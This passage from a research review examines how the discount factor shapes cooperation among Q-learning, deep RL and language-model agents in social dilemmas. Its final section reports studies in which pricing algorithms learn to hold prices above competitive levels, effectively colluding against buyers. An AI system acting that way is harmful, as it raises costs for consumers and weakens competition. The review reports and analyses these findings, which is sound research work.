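The first and most direct check is Geng and colleagues' stability test. When a game is too large for an experimenter to solve the Bellman equations, they can freeze all but one of the agents and train a new learner to replace the remaining one. If the new learner does better by defecting, the original cooperation wasn't stable.

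Goll and colleagues recommend the second check because an agent's behaviour can look constant while one of its estimates is still changing. Running the experiment for longer is a weaker substitute. The cooperation in their example would have looked permanent in a run of one million steps.

High starting Q-values prevent the temporary cooperation that Goll and colleagues found, but they also lead ε-greedy learners into the boundary state, so an experimenter should try both high and low starting values. Setting γ to 0 reveals the ε-greedy cycles, but this test doesn't distinguish temporary from stable cooperation, because temporary cooperation disappears at γ = 0 and stable cooperation usually does too.

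Updating every action equally distinguishes stable cooperation from the two patterns that only resemble it, as long as the agents start close enough to the cooperative outcome to stay there. The turn-taking in the 2019 experiment already passes this test, because the noise-free equations update every action in every state at each step.

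## Deep reinforcement learning and language-model agents

A table of Q-values needs a separate entry for every action in every state. This is manageable for two boats or a memory of one round, but in the grid simulations in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, agents with many neighbours already had too little experience of many states. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes an observation, such as an image, and outputs an estimate for each action. It learns towards the same target as Q-learning, so γ enters in the same place. However, all the estimates share the network's weights, so correcting one also shifts others, which the stability proofs for small tables don't cover.

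### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games in which cooperating or defecting takes many steps. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks in two such games, both played on a grid where each agent sees only the squares near it.

In Gathering, agents collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward, but the shooter can collect all the apples while the rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent use of the beam as defection. In Wolfpack, defection means hunting alone. Two wolves chase a prey, and each gets a larger reward for a capture if both are nearby.

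The researchers varied three properties of the agents: the discount factor (0.99 by default), the amount of past experience each agent stored for training, and the size of its network.

| What they increased | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount factor** | More defection | More defection |
| **Stored experience** | Less defection | Less defection |
| **Network size** | More defection | Less defection |

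A higher discount factor therefore had the opposite effect to the one it has in most of the table-based experiments. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happens in Gathering because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to attack and gains an extra 0.1 apples per step for 25 steps, starting five steps later. With these invented numbers, the extra apples are worth 0.55 at γ = 0.9 and 2.11 at γ = 0.99, so attacking is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.94. The delayed reward in Gathering comes from defecting, rather than from restraint as in the fishery. When apples grew back very quickly, agents left each other alone even at the higher discount factor, because one agent couldn't collect them all.

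It is harder to explain why a higher γ reduced cooperation in Wolfpack. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a quick capture for a larger reward later, so a higher γ should favour cooperation. Leibo and colleagues don't explain this result. High discount factors can make value estimates noisier, and the noise may have hurt hunting together more because it is the harder behaviour to learn. The researchers use that difficulty to explain why larger networks hunted together more. Training larger networks at several discount factors would be one way to test whether noise was the cause.

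### Harvest and Cleanup

Two searches found no newer gridworld studies that vary γ. Harvest would be a good game for such a study because it resembles the fishery. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too many destroy the supply.

*Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier findings from a version of the apple-harvesting game in which agents can temporarily remove each other with a beam. The agents first explore, then strip the field, and finally learn to remove enough rivals for the apples to recover. The apples survive although no agent has learned restraint. A higher discount factor could preserve the apples by increasing either restraint or aggression, so a study of γ in this game would have to record how often agents use the beam as well as how many apples remain.

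Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, changed the agents' rewards and not their discount factors. They trained pairs of actor-critic networks in a version of Harvest where the beam fines a rival without removing it:

| What each agent tried to maximise | Joint reward per step |
|---|---|
| **Its own reward** | 0.49 |
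| **The pair's average reward** | 0.58 |
| **A mix of both agents' returns that favours equality** | 0.72 |

Agents in the second row had nothing to gain at each other's expense, but they still stripped the field. Conflicting interests can't explain that, so these networks probably failed to learn how valuable restraint was. A discount threshold calculated from incentives would not account for this kind of failure. The comparison used only one random seed, though, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

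In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns no direct reward. In all ten runs with selfish agents, one agent did the cleaning and the other took most of the apples. Cleaning can benefit a selfish agent that values later rewards, even if its partner never helps. Because only one agent cooperates in such an outcome, "cooperation rises with γ" would describe it poorly.

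### Language models that read their discount factor

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play a donation game in which cooperating costs the donor c = 1 and gives the recipient b = 5. Each group had nine agents, and no pair met twice. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message ("gossip") about the donor. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, so a donor with a good reputation could expect help in its next encounter. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium when the discount factor γ is at least c/b = 0.2.

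The researchers ran the game at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, with five random seeds each. They also ran it without gossip at 0.99. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors cooperated:

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99, no gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode** | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| **o4-mini** | 1 | 97 | 98 | 0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 4 | 36 | 69 | 0 |
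| **Kimi-K2** | 52 | 65 | 73 | 0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode** | 27 | 90 | 94 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 100 | 100 | 99 | 36 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 50 | 62 | 60 | 8 |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 24 | 1 | 94 | 0 |

These language-model agents are given their discount factor as a number in the prompt and reason about it. Their weights don't change during the game. A Q-learner, by contrast, has γ built into its update and can only learn by playing whether cooperation earns more reward. The experiment therefore tests whether language models can work out their incentives and act on them. It doesn't show at what discount factor a learning process would arrive at cooperation.

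The models' written reasoning shows this difference. At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek's reasoning mode estimated that cooperating was worth about 2 and defecting about −0.33. The first figure is correct, since −1 + 5(0.5) − 0.25 + 5(0.125) − … = 2. The second is what an agent would get if it defected once, lost its reputation for good, and still kept donating. An agent that stopped donating would get 0, which is also less than 2, so the model was right that cooperating was worth more. At γ = 0.1, the same calculation gives about −0.5 for cooperating, and the model defected.

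DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini followed the theory most closely. Their behavior changed somewhere between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which is consistent with a threshold of 0.2 but too wide a range to pinpoint it. Some of the other differences are probably noise. LLaMA's 24% at γ = 0.1 has a standard error of 19 percentage points, so the apparent fall to 1% at γ = 0.5 is weak evidence of a real difference.

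GPT-4o mini cooperated almost all the time at every discount factor, and 96% of the time when the game had a known last round, where defecting is the only equilibrium. At γ = 0.99 its behaviour looks the same as that of DeepSeek's reasoning mode, and only the run at γ = 0.1 shows that GPT-4o mini, unlike DeepSeek, wasn't responding to the incentives.

The prompts also explained how to test a strategy by checking whether deviating from it once would bring a higher return. When Zhu and colleagues removed this explanation at γ = 0.99, DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated in every decision. The researchers didn't repeat this at the lower discount factors, so the models may have needed the explanation to recognise that cooperation isn't worthwhile at γ = 0.1. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

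### Training language models in a dilemma

Training a language model's weights on discounted rewards would be a closer parallel to Q-learning. A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that do this in social dilemmas and report results at different discount factors.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The discount factor was 0.9, well above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5. They renamed the actions A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall what they had read about the game.

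The standard training method in these experiments was a version of GRPO, in which the model plays many games and a move becomes more likely if the discounted return that followed it was above average. Models from several families initially showed some cooperation, but this training taught them to defect.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the update. If an agent has recently done better than average, the term favours moves that help the other agent, and if it has done worse, moves that hurt the other agent. The trained agents cooperated with each other and earned an average of 2.96 per round, close to the payoff of 3 for full cooperation. Without the extra term, agents with the same model and discount factor earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection.

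The researchers also froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new one against it with ordinary GRPO. The new agent learned to cooperate. So an agent trained with GRPO can learn to cooperate when its partner already rewards cooperation, but two agents that both train with GRPO from the start end up defecting. The gap between stability and selection therefore also appears in networks with billions of weights.

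The games' fixed length is a complication because, if agents know which round is last, defecting throughout is the only equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. However, Piche and colleagues report that training with games of random length made no difference. They tried discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96 when tuning Advantage Alignment but didn't publish separate results for each, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of γ.

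### What a reported cooperation rate measures

Garrido-Merchán argues that cooperation rates depend at least as much on the agents' architecture, their discount factor and whether they share a source of randomness as on the learning algorithm. Architecture matters because agents need some memory to punish a defection. A language model has this memory if its prompt includes the history of play. A shared random signal lets agents coordinate, for example on whose turn it is to get the better payoff. A comparison of two algorithms is controlled only if all three factors are held constant.

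His main example is the one described earlier, with defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6, on either side of the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2. He adds that the kind of punishment matters. Against tit-for-tat in the same game, alternating between defection and cooperation is worth more than always cooperating unless γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, the values are 7.81 and 7.5. Two architectures that lead to different punishments could therefore produce different cooperation rates at 0.6, even with the same algorithm.

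Some of the evidence supports him. Changing one number in the prompt took DeepSeek's reasoning mode from no cooperation to full cooperation, and changing the size of the network altered how much Leibo and colleagues' agents defected. The choice of partners also matters. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against randomly chosen neighbours. With more neighbours, an agent faces the same strategy for fewer rounds in a row, which has a similar effect to lowering γ. Two experiments with the same configured γ can therefore give agents quite different incentives to cooperate.

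But "at least as much" is too strong as a general claim, because learners often miss equilibria that exist. Piche and colleagues changed only the algorithm, keeping the model, its access to the history and the discount factor the same, and found that one algorithm led to almost full cooperation and another to none. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners also missed cooperative equilibria at discount factors well above the grim-trigger threshold, and in Ding and colleagues' game, changing the learning rate alone changed the discount factor needed for cooperation.

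Learners can also cooperate where no equilibrium supports it, as Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless Q-learners did.

His practical advice still holds. Experimenters should report the discount factor and what the agents can remember, and preferably test several discount factors. A single run at 0.6 can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the algorithm. Comparing two algorithms at both 0.4 and 0.6 would be more informative, because if only one of them cooperates at 0.6, the threshold can't fully explain the difference.

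### When cooperation harms buyers

Competing sellers face a similar dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the others, but they all earn more if nobody does. Cooperation between them is collusion, so a higher discount factor can harm buyers by making high prices easier to sustain.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95 chose from 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. They settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one learner to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this response as a learned punishment.

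Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. On average, prices were about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when the researchers froze one seller's policy and calculated the other seller's best reply, that reply raised the second seller's discounted profit by an average of 17.5%. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by changing its policy.

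Other tests also cast doubt on the idea of punishment. In most pairs, the rival made the same price cut whether the other seller was forced to raise its price or lower it. When the researchers matched sellers with a partner that used grim trigger, 77% undercut it within four periods and lost its cooperation for good. These sellers had kept prices high because they had stopped exploring and never found the more profitable alternatives. Longer training narrowed the gap, but in five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, the best reply still gained 10.4%. All of these tests used γ = 0.95, so they don't show how prices change with the discount factor.

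*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) examines how Q-learners set prices when demand fluctuates. When demand is temporarily high, undercutting brings a larger immediate profit, but the future profit at risk stays about the same. Q-learners with a medium discount factor lowered their prices during booms, which reduces the temptation to undercut, and kept prices relatively high when demand was weak. Rigid prices otherwise predominated. A regulator might mistake the price cuts during booms for competition.

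Sellers can also reach high prices without valuing the future, as Banchio and Mantegazza's two firms did. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this for simpler software that estimates demand with a flawed model and then sets the price that looks best. These prices don't depend on a threat of punishment, which a lower discount factor would weaken. Such software may matter more in practice than Q-learning, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices.

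According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices are generally lawful if autonomous algorithms reach them without communicating, because illegal collusion requires an agreement. One proposed test for collusion looks for strategies that punish undercutting, but it would miss sellers whose high prices don't depend on punishment. The paper also cites field evidence that pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one gas station. A station without competitors has nobody to collude with, so this suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show whether the algorithms gave any weight to future profits.
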